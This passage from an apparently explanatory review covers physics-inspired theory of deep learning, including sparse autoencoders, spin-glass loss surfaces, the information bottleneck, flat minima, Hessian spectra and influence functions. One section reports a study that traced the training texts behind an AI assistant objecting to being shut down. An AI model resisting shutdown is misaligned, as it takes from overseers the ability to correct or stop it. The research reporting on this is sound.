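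Variance is also a poor guide to how much a direction affects the model's output. Shi and colleagues describe an SAE that used 593 latents for a direction that had almost no effect on the output beyond the first token. In a 2026 experiment at Anthropic, researchers split the activation patterns for concepts into two parts without using an SAE. One part contained only 6–7% of the variance, but swapping it between two concepts brought the second concept into the model's top five outputs in 59% of trials, compared with 5% when they swapped the rest. Nobody outside Anthropic appears to have repeated the experiment, but if it holds up, an SAE could capture most of the variance and still miss much of what affects the output.

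### Latents that split and disappear

Increasing the number of latents often changes which features an SAE seems to find. A latent for scientists may split into latents for Einstein, Turing and Goeppert-Mayer. *Towards Worst-Case Guarantees with Scale-Aware Interpretability* (Greenspan, Berman and colleagues, 2026) likens this splitting to a change of resolution in physics. The finer latents could reflect finer features in the network, but the training objective can also favor splitting when no finer features exist. When Makelov and colleagues generated data from two clusters in 100 dimensions, a random dictionary of 1,000 latents had a lower loss than the best dictionary of two latents.

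A latent can also fail to activate on some inputs that contain its feature, an effect called absorption. Suppose a network has one direction for words that begin with S and another, at right angles to it, for the word "short". On "short", both features have strength 1, so an SAE with one latent for each has a penalty proportional to 2. If the "short" latent instead points halfway between the two directions, it can reconstruct the activations by itself with a strength of √2, or about 1.4. The reconstruction is just as good and the penalty is lower, but the latent for S is now inactive on a word that begins with S.

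Chanin and colleagues found this case in Gemma-2-2B, where one latent detected words beginning with S fairly well but did not respond to "short". In their tests on first letters, absorption became more common in larger and sparser SAEs, with average rates of up to about 35%. Anyone who looks only at the passages where a latent is most active will not notice the words it fails to detect.

### Null models for interpretability

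Readable descriptions of latents are weaker evidence of learned features than they seem. In 2021 Bolukbasi and colleagues asked people to look for patterns in the sentences that most strongly activated directions in BERT. People found patterns for 80% of the model's own coordinates and 82% of random directions, but for only 14% of random sets of sentences. In 2025 Thomas Heap and colleagues found that SAEs trained on transformers with random weights had latents about as interpretable as those from trained transformers. One likely reason is that even a random network produces similar activations each time a word is repeated, so a latent can respond to a word or group of words even if the network has learned nothing.

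Korznikov and colleagues instead kept the trained language model and restricted the SAE. In one variant, each dictionary direction had to keep a cosine similarity of at least 0.8 with its random starting value. This variant scored 0.88 on interpretability, compared with 0.90 for an ordinary SAE, and was just as good for editing facts such as which country Paris is in.

However, a direction can learn a lot while keeping a cosine of 0.8 with its starting value. It can still reach a cosine of 0.6 with a feature orthogonal to that starting value, whereas the cosine between random directions in 2,304 dimensions is typically about 0.02. Freezing the dictionary completely reduced explained variance from 0.85 to 0.58 and the editing score from about 0.73 to about 0.6. But the frozen and ordinary SAEs both scored 0.70 on a test of whether one latent could identify a given topic, so that test is very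 weak evidence of what an SAE has learned.

Another of their tests used artificial data with 3,200 known features in 100 dimensions, about 20 of them active at a time. When some features were much rarer than others, three of the four SAE designs explained about 71% of the variance but recovered only 7–9% of the features. The fourth, TopK, recovered 43%, and it recovered 99.9% when all features were equally common. This is a hard test by the standards of compressed sensing, because k ln(n/k), for k active features out of n, is about 101 and there are only 100 dimensions. One of the Gemma SAEs has 160 active latents out of 73,728, which gives a value of about 980, well below its 2,304 dimensions. The poor recovery may therefore exaggerate the problem in real models, but it shows that an SAE can reconstruct its data well with the wrong dictionary.

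SAEs look better on tasks where the right answer is known. Karvonen and colleagues trained them on a transformer that had learned chess from lists of moves, and measured how well the latents could reconstruct the board. The best SAE scored 0.85, against 0.01 for SAEs trained on a random transformer. Linear probes trained with the correct answers scored 0.98.

### Negative results and replies

In March 2025 Google DeepMind's interpretability team reported that SAEs had done worse than ordinary linear probes at detecting harmful intent in prompts, and said it would give SAE research lower priority. Also that year, Kantamneni and colleagues tested SAE-based probes with scarce data, unbalanced classes, wrong labels and shifted data, and found that on average they did worse than standard probes in every setting. In tests by Wu and colleagues the same year, SAEs could not compete with simpler methods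 at steering a model or detecting concepts.

Kenny Peng and colleagues replied that SAEs are better suited to discovering unknown concepts than to acting on known ones. This defence is reasonable because a probe needs labelled examples of whatever it is supposed to detect. But discovery is also harder to evaluate, since there is no list of unknown concepts to check SAEs against. Korznikov and colleagues present their results as a criticism of the tests rather than a verdict on SAEs.

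By 2026 researchers had improved both the method and the tests. Matryoshka SAEs, which must also reconstruct the activations using only the first part of their dictionary, show less absorption. They scored highest on five of the eight measures in the SAEBench benchmark, but an audit then found two of the eight unreliable. On one of those two, an artificial SAE given correct features scored below 11 of 35 trained SAEs.

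Other researchers use related models called transcoders, which imitate what a layer computes instead of rebuilding its activations. Anthropic used them in 2025 to trace how Claude 3.5 Haiku reached particular answers, and judged the explanations satisfying for about a quarter of the prompts it tried. Extending such explanations to all inputs raises a new problem, which *A Toy Model of Interference Weights* (Olah, Turner and Conerly, 2025) calls a central issue. If the directions of two features overlap slightly, the weights connect them slightly, even when the connection has no purpose. With 100,000 features in each of two layers, there are 10 billion pairs to sort through.

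### Which guarantees carry over?

The storage result from compressed sensing applies well to neural networks. The mathematics is the same whether the components are edges in a photograph or features in a network, and the toy networks learned to share dimensions among features through ordinary training.

The recovery guarantees require the true dictionary, and an SAE has only an estimate of it. *Toward Identifiable Sparse Autoencoders* (2026) proves that under certain assumptions two trained SAEs must have nearly the same dictionary. One assumption is that both SAEs reconstruct the activations with a small error, which is hard to meet when the reconstructions miss a fifth or more of the variance. In one experiment, 94% of the latents in a small SAE had a counterpart in another SAE trained from a different random start, with a cosine similarity of at least 0.7. In other experiments, many individual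 latents did not reappear, although the subspaces they covered did.

Researchers can't check that feature directions overlap little without knowing the true directions, and features that occur together may well point in similar directions. Researchers also partly guess the sparsity, because they choose roughly how many latents may be active. Chanin and Garriga-Alonso report that setting this number too low or too high produces latents that mix several features. Some features, such as the circle formed by the months of the year, may not be single directions.

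So no theorem from compressed sensing guarantees that a given latent is a real feature of the network. Researchers have to test latents one at a time by intervening on them, as Chanin and colleagues did with the latent for "short". Deleting that latent lowered the model's score for the correct first letter, relative to the other letters, by more than 6, while deleting any other latent changed the score by less than 0.5.

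## Which borrowed ideas have failed or stayed analogies?

Sparse coding at least gave researchers individual latents to test, while some other borrowed ideas have produced less. Spin-glass models of the loss surface, the information bottleneck and the theory of flat minima each started from a real observation, but researchers then made broader claims than later tests supported. Tests cannot yet refute most claims based on renormalisation.

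### Loss surfaces as spin glasses

Around 1990, small networks were known for training unreliably. Large networks turned out to be more consistent, with different runs ending at similar losses. Choromanska, Henaff and colleagues (2014) tried to explain this in *The Loss Surfaces of Multilayer Networks* by turning the loss into the energy of a spin glass.

They started from the exact fact that the output of a ReLU network is a sum over all the paths from the inputs to the output. Each path contributes its input times the weights along it, or zero if any unit on the path is off. In the small network from the first section, with the input (2, 1), the two paths through the first hidden unit contribute 2·1·2 = 4 and 1·1·2 = 2. The paths through the second would contribute 10 and −15, but that unit is off, so the output is 4 + 2 = 6.

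The energy of a spherical spin glass is also a sum of products, each multiplied by its own independent random number. To make the two match, Choromanska and colleagues made several assumptions, which they called "possibly unrealistic". They assumed that every path has an independent random input, although two paths in the example start from the same 2. They assumed that paths switch on at random, whatever the input, although the second unit is off because 2 − 3 is negative. They also assumed that a few distinct weights could replace all the others, that these appear about equally often in every combination, and that their squares have a fixed sum.

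Existing theorems then show that in a very large spin glass, nearly all the local minima lie in a narrow band just above the lowest possible energy. For products of three weights, the band covers about the lowest 1.5% of the range between the minimum and the average energy. Above the band, almost every point with zero slope is a saddle, from which the surface still falls in many directions. Gradient descent should therefore get past the saddles and stop at one of many minima that are about equally good.

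As a test, Choromanska and colleagues trained 1,000 networks at each of five sizes on shrunken MNIST digits. The final losses clustered more tightly in the larger networks, as they did in simulated spin glasses. This is weak evidence, because fluctuations shrink with size in many kinds of systems. The networks also had only one hidden layer, so the matching spin glass multiplies weights in pairs. That model has just two minima, equally deep, and therefore no band of minima.

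Kawaguchi (2016), in *Deep Learning without Poor Local Minima*, noticed a more basic problem, which is that the labels and the nonlinearity both disappear from the formula once all the assumptions are in place. The theory therefore gives the same loss surface for correctly labelled digits and randomly labelled ones. Kawaguchi proved that in deep linear networks with squared loss, under mild conditions on the data, every local minimum is a global one. He extended this result to ReLU networks using parts of only two of the original assumptions, but one was still that units switch on independently of the input.

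Even without bad minima, training can be slow. For an output w₁w₂ with a target of 1, the loss at zero weights curves downwards in the direction where both weights grow together, so gradient descent can escape. For w₁w₂w₃, every second derivative is zero there, and escape is much slower. Kawaguchi proved that linear networks with more than one hidden layer have saddles of this kind. Baskerville, Keating and colleagues later extended the spin-glass calculation beyond the ReLU in *The Loss Surfaces of Neural Networks with General Activation Functions* (2020) and reported both strengths and weaknesses of the approach.

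After sudden cooling, a glass ages, which means that it changes more slowly the longer it has been cold. Baity-Jesi and colleagues (2018), in *Comparing Dynamics*, looked for ageing in four kinds of neural network, up to a ResNet18. The networks aged while the loss was falling. Once the loss was close to zero, the ageing stopped and the weights drifted along the bottom of the loss surface, whereas a spin glass keeps ageing and stays stuck above its lowest energy. Ageing also appeared in a very wide network that probably has no barriers between its minima, so it isn't a sign of a rugged surface. Typical glassy behaviour appeared only when the researchers cut the hidden layer to 10 units, too few to fit the data, but the spin-glass theory was meant for large networks.

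Kerr Winter and Janssen (2024), in *Glassy dynamics in deep neural networks*, applied stricter tests to about ten thousand small networks, using artificial thermal noise instead of random batches. In a glass, rearrangement slows sharply near a critical temperature, and neighbouring particles temporarily trap one another. The networks showed neither effect. Some ageing appeared in networks that were too small or had a penalty on large weights, but never in unpenalised networks large enough to fit the data. One measure of how fast the weights change fell roughly as 1/√t, where t is time, as a simple theory of glasses predicts. However, the paper's formula for weights that wander freely, with no loss surface, gives the same decay at long times.

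The original observation still holds, but with a different explanation. Huang and Deng cite a proof by Quynh Nguyen that in certain networks with enough spare weights, all the weight settings with loss below any given value form one connected region, so no bad valley can be cut off from the good ones. *Random matrix theory and the loss surfaces of neural networks* (2023) notes that more recent work uses spin glasses as a manageable setting for studying gradient descent, without deriving them from a network.

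Researchers are still trying to match spin-glass models more closely to neural networks. *A Spin Glass Characterization of Neural Networks* (2025) describes individual networks instead of random families of networks. *High-Dimensional Latents Should Be Diagnosed Through Phase Structure* (2026) treats an autoencoder's activations as the spins and checks the resulting predictions on trained models.

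### The information bottleneck

The mutual information between two quantities is the number of bits that knowing one reveals about the other. Identifying one image from a set of eight equally likely images takes 3 bits. Activations that show only which half of the set contains the image provide 1 bit. In 1999 Naftali Tishby and colleagues proposed that a good summary of an input keeps information about the label and discards the rest.

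In 2017 Ravid Shwartz-Ziv and Tishby trained small tanh networks on an artificial task with 12 binary inputs. They reported that the hidden layers gained information about the label in a short first phase, then lost information about the input in a much longer second phase. They attributed this compression to the noise of SGD and argued that the compression explains why networks generalise.

An ordinary network is deterministic, so if the 4,096 possible inputs all produce different activations, however slight the differences, the activations identify the input exactly. The mutual information between input and activations is then 12 bits before, during and after training. For continuous inputs it is usually infinite. Shwartz-Ziv and Tishby got a value that changed during training by sorting each activation into one of 30 bins, so their result depended on the choice of bins.

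A single unit shows the effect. Suppose it computes tanh(wx) for four equally likely inputs, −3, −1, 1 and 3, and the bins are 0.5 wide:

| Weight w | Outputs | Bins occupied | Measured information |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0.01 | −0.03, −0.01, 0.01, 0.03 | 2 | 1 bit |
| 0.3 | −0.72, −0.29, 0.29, 0.72 | 4 | 2 bits |
| 3 | −1.000, −0.995, 0.995, 1.000 | 2 | 1 bit |

The measured information rises and then falls only because the weight grows. The four outputs remain distinct, but tanh saturates and pushes them into the outermost bins. With a ReLU and the same bin width, the measured information keeps rising, from 0 to 0.8 to 1.5 bits.

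Andrew Saxe and colleagues reported in 2018 that their tanh networks compressed during training and their ReLU networks mostly did not. Training on the full dataset at every step, which removes the noise from sampling batches, produced just as much compression. Some networks also generalised well without compressing. When part of the input was irrelevant to the task, networks lost information about that part while they were fitting the data, rather than in a later phase.

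Shwartz-Ziv and Tishby replied that the estimates for ReLU networks were flawed. In 2019 Ivan Chelombiev and colleagues used bins that adapted to the range of the activations, and saw compression in some ReLU networks but not in others.

Ziv Goldfeld and colleagues repaired the definition the same year by adding random noise to every unit. With noise of size 0.1, the outputs 0.995 and 1.000 are hard to tell apart, so the information is finite and can fall. Some of these noisy networks did compress, because examples of the same class gathered into tight clusters. Goldfeld and colleagues showed that the binned measurements in ordinary networks also track clustering. The 2017 plots therefore recorded a real change in the geometry of the activations, but not a loss of information, since the next layer of a network without noise can still multiply a gap of 0.005 by 1,000.

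The claim that training generally includes a compression phase, and that this phase explains generalisation, has not held up. The information bottleneck is better founded as a training objective. In 2016, Alexander Alemi and colleagues trained networks with built-in noise and an explicit penalty on the information the network keeps about its input. The noise makes that information well defined.

### Flat minima

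Sepp Hochreiter and Jürgen Schmidhuber argued in 1997 that networks generalise better from flat minima, where small changes to the weights barely alter the loss. One reason is that the loss on new data can have its minimum at different weights from the training loss. If the two minima are 0.1 apart along a direction with curvature 200, the loss on new data is ½ · 200 · 0.1² = 1 higher at the training minimum than at its own. With a curvature of 2, it is only 0.01 higher. In 2016 Nitish Keskar and colleagues reported that training with large batches led to sharper minima and worse test accuracy.

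Laurent Dinh and colleagues showed in 2017 that a network's sharpness, the curvature of its loss, can change while its function stays the same. For example, the network w₂ReLU(w₁x) gives identical outputs for every x whether its weights (w₁, w₂) are (1, 1) or (10, 0.1), so both pairs generalise equally well. But when the network is trained on the input 1 with the target 1, the sharpness is w₁² + w₂², which is 2 for the first pair and about 100 for the second.

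This rules out sharpness alone as an explanation of generalisation, but sharpness and generalisation may still be correlated in networks trained in practice. With small steps, gradient descent hardly changes w₁² − w₂² in this example, so training that starts with balanced weights won't end at (10, 0.1).

Huang and Deng say that statistical physics resolves the ambiguity through local entropy, which measures the volume of low-loss settings around a solution. That claim seems too strong, because local entropy covers only settings within a certain distance of the solution, and rescaling changes distances. In the example, the strip of low-loss settings is about seven times thinner near (10, 0.1) than near (1, 1), so the local entropy differs.

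A more direct repair is to measure sharpness by changing each weight in proportion to its size. In the example, the curvature for such relative changes is 2 at both points. Measures of this kind have a mixed record. In 2019 Yiding Jiang and colleagues compared more than 40 measures on over 10,000 convolutional networks, and sharpness measures that allowed for the size of the weights were among the best. In 2020 Gintare Karolina Dziugaite and colleagues found that no measure they tested was reliable under every change in the training set-up. In 2023 Maksym Andriushchenko and colleagues, working mainly with transformers, found that rescaling-invariant sharpness mostly reflected training settings such as the learning rate, and that in several cases sharper models did better on data unlike the training set.

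Sharpness-aware minimisation, a method from 2020, lowers the loss at slightly perturbed weights and often improves test accuracy. This is good evidence that the method works, but weaker evidence for the theory that flatter solutions generalise better. In 2023 Kaiyue Wen and colleagues found cases where some of the flattest solutions generalised badly, yet the method still found solutions that generalised well.

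### Renormalisation

Physicists use renormalisation to work out which details of a system still matter at larger scales. In a row of magnets where each influences only its neighbours and has a correlation of 0.8 with the next, magnets two places apart have a correlation of 0.8² = 0.64. If we ignore every second magnet, the rest form a row of the same kind, with a correlation of 0.64 between neighbours. Repeating the step gives correlations of 0.41, 0.17 and 0.03. Any starting correlation below 1 shrinks towards zero in this way, so the magnets look independent at large enough scales.

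Each step is a coarse-graining. Physicists call a detail relevant if its effect grows from step to step and irrelevant if its effect shrinks. Systems that differ only in irrelevant details look the same on large scales, a property called universality.

In 2014, Pankaj Mehta and David Schwab published an exact mapping between one form of renormalisation and deep networks made of stacked restricted Boltzmann machines, in which each layer learns the probabilities of patterns in the layer below. When they trained a stack on a grid of simulated magnets, the hidden units came to respond to small blocks of neighbouring magnets, much like the blocks physicists use in renormalisation.

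The mapping is exact partly because it defines the coarse-graining step from the network's own energy function. Training does not require the hidden layer to keep the large-scale behaviour and drop the rest. Satoshi Iso and colleagues tested the comparison in 2018 by passing patterns repeatedly through a single trained machine. The patterns moved towards the critical temperature of the magnets, whereas renormalisation moves a system away from it. The mapping also does not cover ordinary networks trained on labelled data by gradient descent.

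Choosing every second magnet makes sense because the magnets have an order. Hidden units in a fully connected layer have no neighbours, and we can reorder them without changing the network's function. Even in physics, a poor choice causes trouble. Greenspan and colleagues note that simply removing magnets from a two-dimensional grid leaves an exact but hard-to-use description with long-range interactions.

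For networks, they list candidate scales including the length of the context, the size of a kernel's eigenvalues and, in diffusion models, the amount of noise. Diffusion models are their clearest example, because each denoising step adds finer detail to the image. But they call even this parallel incomplete, because a diffusion model transforms individual samples and does not follow a system in equilibrium as its scale changes.

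Greenspan and colleagues propose scale-aware interpretability, a research programme that aims to describe a network with a few coarse features and to bound how much everything left out can affect a chosen behaviour. If an output is 3a + 0.01b and b stays between −1 and 1, ignoring b changes the output by at most 0.01. But if the output also contains a term 1,000bc, ignoring b can change it a great deal when c is large. Sparse autoencoders come with no such bound, and their average reconstruction error is a poor guide to rare cases. Greenspan and colleagues do not claim that networks are renormalisable in the physicist's strict sense, and they don't expect universality to hold in general.

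The programme is still mostly a plan. Its two main goals are a toy model of how features combine across scales and a general tool for extracting them, and Greenspan and colleagues leave both to future work. The recent work they cite includes a less idealised theory of universality in networks, a way to identify features with the neural tangent kernel, software that generates data with a known hierarchy, and a candidate scale based on how text divides into tokens. None of these yet provides the promised limit for a large model. They would count it as a failure if removing the supposedly irrelevant parts noticeably changed the model's behaviour, which would mean that the scale, the cut-off or the measure of relevance was wrong.

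### Why other transfers worked

Sharpness fails as a measure of generalisation, but it correctly predicts when gradient descent becomes unstable. Rescaling the weights can change how gradient descent behaves without changing the network's predictions. With weights (10, 0.1), a learning rate of 0.1 is far too large, while with weights (1, 1) it is safe. A quantity that depends on this scaling can therefore explain training, but it can't by itself explain how well the trained network generalises. Binned information has a similar weakness, because it depends on bins that the network doesn't use.

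Mean-field theory applies the independence assumption to a network's starting weights, where it holds. The spin-glass model also needs the paths through the network to be independent as it processes real data, which is impossible because the paths share inputs and units.

Successful transfers also made predictions that were unlikely to be right by accident, such as the limit of 2/η on sharpness. By contrast, tighter clustering of losses, ageing and a decay of 1/√t all have ordinary explanations unrelated to glass physics. Renormalisation could still pass a test like the one for sharpness if someone states in advance a limit on the effect of the discarded details and then looks for cases that exceed it.

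## What makes these tools hard to use on the largest models?

Researchers have confirmed the limit of 2/η on sharpness many times, but mostly in small networks. One reason is the size of the Hessian, which has an entry for every pair of weights. For a model with 7 billion weights, that is 4.9 × 10¹⁹ entries. At four bytes per number, the Hessian would take up about 200 exabytes, compared with 28 gigabytes for the weights.

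### Measuring a matrix without writing it down

Many questions about the Hessian, H, can be answered from its products with a few vectors. To estimate the product Hv, move the weights a small distance ε along v and compute the gradient, do the same in the opposite direction, and compare:

Hv ≈ (∇L(w + εv) − ∇L(w − εv)) / 2ε

For example, the loss a² + ab + b² has the gradient (2a + b, a + 2b), and its Hessian has the rows (2, 1) and (1, 2). At a = b = 1, with v = (1, 0) and ε = 0.01, the two gradients are (3.02, 3.01) and (2.98, 2.99). Their difference divided by 2ε gives Hv = (2, 1), the first column of the Hessian. Software can also compute the product exactly by differentiating ∇L · v. According to *Hessian Surgery* (2026), this takes two backward passes through the network and about as much memory as one gradient.

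Power iteration finds the sharpness by repeatedly multiplying a vector by H. In the example, starting from (1, 0) gives (2, 1), (5, 4), (14, 13) and (41, 40). The direction approaches (1, 1), and each step stretches the vector by a factor closer to 3, the largest eigenvalue. The method is slow when the two largest eigenvalues are close. If they are 200 and 190, it takes about 90 steps to shrink the component along the second eigenvector, relative to the component along the first, to 1% of its initial value.

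The Lanczos method makes each new vector perpendicular to all the earlier ones and records how H acts on them in a small table, which has 100 rows after 100 steps. The extreme eigenvalues of this table are usually close to those of H. However, rounding errors gradually make the vectors less perpendicular, and the method then finds spurious copies of the same eigenvalue, known as ghosts. The algorithm in *A Defense of the Quadratic Model* (2026) prevents this by correcting each new vector against all the earlier ones, which requires storing them all. For 7 billion weights, 100 vectors take up 2.8 terabytes.

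Random vectors give information about the whole spectrum. If the entries of v are randomly 1 or −1, the average of v · Hv is the sum of the eigenvalues, called the trace. In the example, (1, 1) gives 6 and (1, −1) gives 2, and their average, 4, is the sum of the eigenvalues 3 and 1. Similarly, running the Lanczos method from several random vectors gives a smoothed histogram of all the eigenvalues.

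These methods are now practical for large models. *HessFormer* (Granziol, 2025) introduced software for this purpose and stated that nobody had published the full Hessian spectrum of a model with more than 7 billion weights. *Hessian Spectral Analysis at Foundation Model Scale* (Granziol and Juarev, 2026) reached 100 billion weights. Its newer software took 22 seconds per Hessian-vector product on eight GPUs for a model with 32 billion weights. Using ten random vectors with 100 steps each requires 1,000 products, which would take about six hours.

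That time is for a batch of only 80 texts, and the largest eigenvalue tends to be higher for a small sample than for the full dataset. Numerical precision is another problem. Granziol and Juarev put the typical error in a product at about 0.00001 with 32-bit numbers and 0.01 with a 16-bit format common in language models. They prove that such errors should barely change the estimated eigenvalues, but the proof assumes that the errors at different steps are independent.

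The singular values of weight matrices take much less computation to find. A 4,096-by-4,096 matrix takes up 67 megabytes, and an ordinary computer can usually find all its singular values in under a minute, without any data or gradients. They are therefore easy to compute for almost any published model, but they provide less information about what the model does.

### Influence functions

Some tools need the inverse of the Hessian, which is harder to compute than the product of the Hessian and a vector. Influence functions are one example. Statisticians developed them in the 1970s to measure how much a single data point affects an estimate, and Koh and Liang brought them to deep learning in 2017. For a language model, influence functions estimate which training texts contributed most to a particular output.

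Suppose the weights minimise the training loss, and one example with gradient g then receives a little extra weight, ε. The minimum moves to where the slopes cancel again, so HΔw + εg = 0 and

Δw = −εH⁻¹g

The mean of 1, 2, 3 and 10 is 4, which minimises the average of ½(w − x)², a loss with curvature 1. Removing the 10 means setting ε to −¼. The gradient of the loss on the 10 is 4 − 10 = −6, so the formula predicts that the mean will fall by 1.5, to 2.5. The true mean of the other three numbers is 2. The formula is more accurate when each example is a smaller share of the data.

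Multiplying the gradient by the inverse of a network's Hessian divides each part of the gradient by an eigenvalue, and most of the eigenvalues are close to zero. An eigenvalue of 0.0001 multiplies its part of the gradient by 10,000, and if any eigenvalue is zero, the inverse doesn't exist. Researchers therefore add a constant, called damping, to every eigenvalue. With damping of 0.01, an eigenvalue of 0.0001 gives a factor of about 99 and an eigenvalue of zero gives 100, so the result depends heavily on the damping value they choose.

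Traditional solvers can take thousands of steps, each requiring about as much computation as a gradient. Before 2023, nobody had used influence functions on a model with more than 300 million weights. *Studying Large Language Model Generalization with Influence Functions* (Grosse, Bae et al., 2023) applied them to a model with 52 billion, using an approximation called EK-FAC. EK-FAC treats a layer's input activations and error signals as independent, so one table for each can describe the layer's curvature. A third table corrects the curvature along each direction formed by combining the first two. For a 4,096-by-4,096 weight matrix, the three tables take up about 200 megabytes, compared with more than a petabyte for the layer's full Hessian.

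In one test, Grosse and colleagues used a conversation in which an AI assistant objected to being shut down. For a model with 810 million weights, the most influential texts shared words such as "continue" and "existing" with the conversation but had little to do with its meaning. For the largest model, the top text was a scene from a novel in which the computer Hal pleads with the crew to stay. The researchers also found a weakness: a text's influence fell almost to zero when its key phrases appeared in the opposite order.

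### What the approximation lost

EK-FAC ignores interactions between layers, and Grosse and colleagues applied it only to the MLP weights. They analysed pretrained models, although the objection to being shut down came from a fine-tuned one. They could also search only a fraction of the training text. One shortcut was to select texts that shared distinctive words with the query, which can miss texts that express the same idea in different words.

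A more basic problem is that influence functions often poorly predict the effect of retraining a network without an example. Researchers now usually interpret them as estimates of a different quantity, the proximal Bregman response, which is how the network would change if it trained a little more with extra weight on the example, while penalties kept its weights and predictions close to their current values. EK-FAC estimates this response about as well as the slow solvers do. But Grosse and colleagues did not test how well the response itself reflects real training, and they expect it to miss large changes such as the formation of complex circuits. *Where's the Indirect Evidence?* (2026), a study of how models learn grammar, uses EK-FAC with the same caution.

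Later studies examined the approximation more closely. *Better Hessians Matter* (2025) gives evidence that influence scores improve with a more faithful Hessian. *Scalable Multi-Stage Influence Function for Large Language Models via Eigenvalue-Corrected Kronecker-Factored Parameterization* (2025) tested the effect of leaving out attention weights in a model with about 1.6 million weights, and the accuracy score fell from 0.612 to 0.523. The paper reports no substantial loss, but the drop is about 15%, and nobody knows how it changes with scale.

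Granziol and Juarev found that ignoring interactions between parts of a language model can make the error in the estimated Hessian about as large as the Hessian itself. This is a reason to doubt the accuracy of EK-FAC, which ignores such interactions, although an inaccurate Hessian might still rank training texts in a useful order.

Another approach, described in *Bayesian Influence Functions for Hessian-Free Data Attribution* (Kreer, 2025), avoids inverting the Hessian. It randomly varies the weights around their trained values and checks whether the losses on two examples rise and fall together. If they do, training on one should help with the other. The paper reports state-of-the-art predictions of the results of retraining experiments and says the method scales to billions of weights. The method relies on the same kind of sampling that Ji and colleagues found unreliable in Pythia-1B,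 so it would need similar checks at that size.

The most direct test is to retrain models on controlled data. Sindlinger, Güven and colleagues (2026) did this in *Under the Influence*, using GPT-2-style models trained on 68 million to 5.6 billion tokens. They tested three approximations on grammar and factual knowledge. The texts ranked as influential were relevant on average, but they did not always contain the grammatical pattern or fact in question, and the share that did differed between grammar and factual knowledge. A high influence score is therefore a reason to read a text, but not proof that the model learned the behaviour from it.

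### Infinite in which order?

Theorists would have to simplify even with unlimited computing power. Many of their results assume that some quantity is infinite, and when more than one is, the result can depend on the order in which they become infinite.

In linear regression with p weights and n examples, the error in the limit of infinite size depends on how p and n grow. Without noise, the fit with the smallest weights fails to recover a share 1 − n/p of the true weight vector's squared length when p is larger than n, and recovers all of it otherwise. The lost share is 0 if n goes to infinity first, 1 if p goes first, and ½ if both grow with p always twice n.

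Language models resemble the last case more than the first two, because developers usually increase the number of weights and the amount of data together. Simon and colleagues point out that taking the number of weights to infinity with a fixed dataset can't reproduce how loss falls with model size. Transformers also have many other sizes that could grow, including the number of attention heads, the length of the context and, in some designs, the number of specialised sub-networks called experts.

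The order in which width and depth go to infinity also matters. In a ReLU layer of width n with the usual random starting weights, the average squared activation fluctuates around its expected value with a relative variance of about 5/n. These fluctuations multiply from layer to layer, so the variance of the logarithm adds up to about 5 × depth/width. Doubling both width and depth therefore leaves it about the same. At width 1,000, the squared activations are typically off by a factor of about 1.25 after 10 layers and 2.7 after 200. If the width becomes infinite first, the fluctuations disappear at every depth, but if the depth becomes infinite first, they grow without limit at every width.

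This calculation applies to networks without residual connections. In residual networks, the outcome depends on how strongly each block's output is scaled down, and Simon and colleagues say it is not yet clear which of the two standard scalings gives the more important limit. This complicates their Discretization Hypothesis, the unproved idea that real networks approximate infinite ones as a weather model on a grid approximates a continuous atmosphere. The weather model approaches one known set of equations as its grid gets finer, but a network could approach several different limits as it grows. Huang and Deng call the effects of finite width and finite data the key frontier beyond these idealised theories.

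### Gaussian data and text

Theorists often replace real data with random vectors whose entries follow a bell curve. In *Random Matrix Theory for Deep Learning*, Liao and Mahoney (2026) show that this can hide much of the difference between nonlinearities. Suppose a wide hidden layer has random weights, its inputs are spread evenly over a high-dimensional sphere, and there are about as many examples as dimensions. The matrix of similarities between the layer's activations then has the same spectrum for any typical nonlinearity, apart from a shift and a change of scale.

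Unrelated random inputs barely overlap, typically by about 0.03 in 1,000 dimensions. The square of this overlap is about 0.001, so the curved part of the nonlinearity has almost no effect and the layer behaves as if it were linear. Two sentences about the same event might overlap by 0.9, which squares to 0.81, and the curvature then matters a great deal. A theory that assumes unrelated random inputs therefore leaves out the nonlinearity's effect on related inputs, which are the ones a network has to learn from.

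These tools also make depth look worse than it should. With tanh layers scaled to keep the variance at 1, the part of the similarity table that depends on the inputs shrinks by about 7% per layer, leaving about 3% after 50 layers. Liao and Mahoney call this a "curse of depth" and attribute it partly to the unstructured inputs. They cite work in which deeper networks separate a mixture of several Gaussian clusters better than shallow ones do.

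Liao and Mahoney use random matrix theory to predict the training and test errors from a fixed dataset when the first layer is random and only the last layer is trained. They apply the formulas to real images of the digits 1 and 2. For deeper trained networks, their approach requires layers so wide that the neural tangent kernel barely changes during training, which excludes feature learning.

Theories that assume Gaussian data sometimes work on other data because many results depend only on the averages and correlations of the inputs. This is a form of universality, and Liao and Mahoney cite a 2025 paper by Mai and Liao on classification problems where it fails. Text is an even harder case. "The dog bit the man" and "the man bit the dog" contain the same words, so no statistic based on word counts can distinguish them. Simon and colleagues suspect that models learn from a fairly small set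 of statistics of their data, but they list finding them as an open problem.

### Averages can miss rare behaviour

Simon and colleagues note that the quantities in deep learning that follow simple laws are usually averages over many weights and examples. Averages are a poor way to find rare failures. Suppose a model's loss is 10 higher than it should be on one prompt in a million. The average loss rises by 0.00001, too little to notice. If each of those prompts has an extra curvature of 1,000 in some shared direction, together they add 0.001 to the Hessian in that direction, far below its outlier eigenvalues. A batch of 80 prompts would almost certainly contain none of them.

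Researchers can use influence functions and sparse autoencoders to examine a single behaviour, but they usually have to know what to look for. A model could therefore have a rare but dangerous behaviour even if its loss and spectrum look normal.

### Who can measure what?

Nearly all of these measurements require access that developers of closed models do not give outsiders. The table lists some of the largest published examples.

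| Measurement | What it requires | Large published example |
|---|---|---|
| Singular values | Weights | Llama 3.1, 8 billion weights (Staats and colleagues) |
| Hessian spectrum | Weights and sample data | 100 billion weights (Granziol and Juarev) |
| Critical sharpness during training | Saved versions and training data | OLMo-2, 7 billion (Kalra and colleagues) |
| Simulated test of the edge of stability | Saved versions and training data | 787 million (Cai and colleagues) |
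| Influence functions | Weights and training data | 52 billion (Grosse and colleagues) |
| Sparse autoencoders | Activations | GPT-4, size undisclosed (OpenAI) |
| Learning-rate transfer with μP | New training runs | GPT-3, 6.7 billion (*Tensor Programs V*) |

By 2025, open-weight models had reached about a trillion weights with Moonshot AI's Kimi K2, ten times as many as the largest model of known size in the table. Granziol and Juarev designed their method for models of a trillion weights, but the largest model whose spectrum they report has 100 billion. Many of the biggest models also send each token through only a few of their experts. If an expert handles one token in 50, measuring its curvature takes 50 times as much text as it would if the expert handled every token.

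Some tools need the training data as well as the weights. Influence functions search the training text, and the limit of 2/η applies to the training loss, but many developers release weights without the data. This is one reason so many studies use Pythia and OLMo, whose developers also released their training data and versions saved during training. Without the training data, a researcher can still measure curvature on public text, but the result is the curvature of a different loss.

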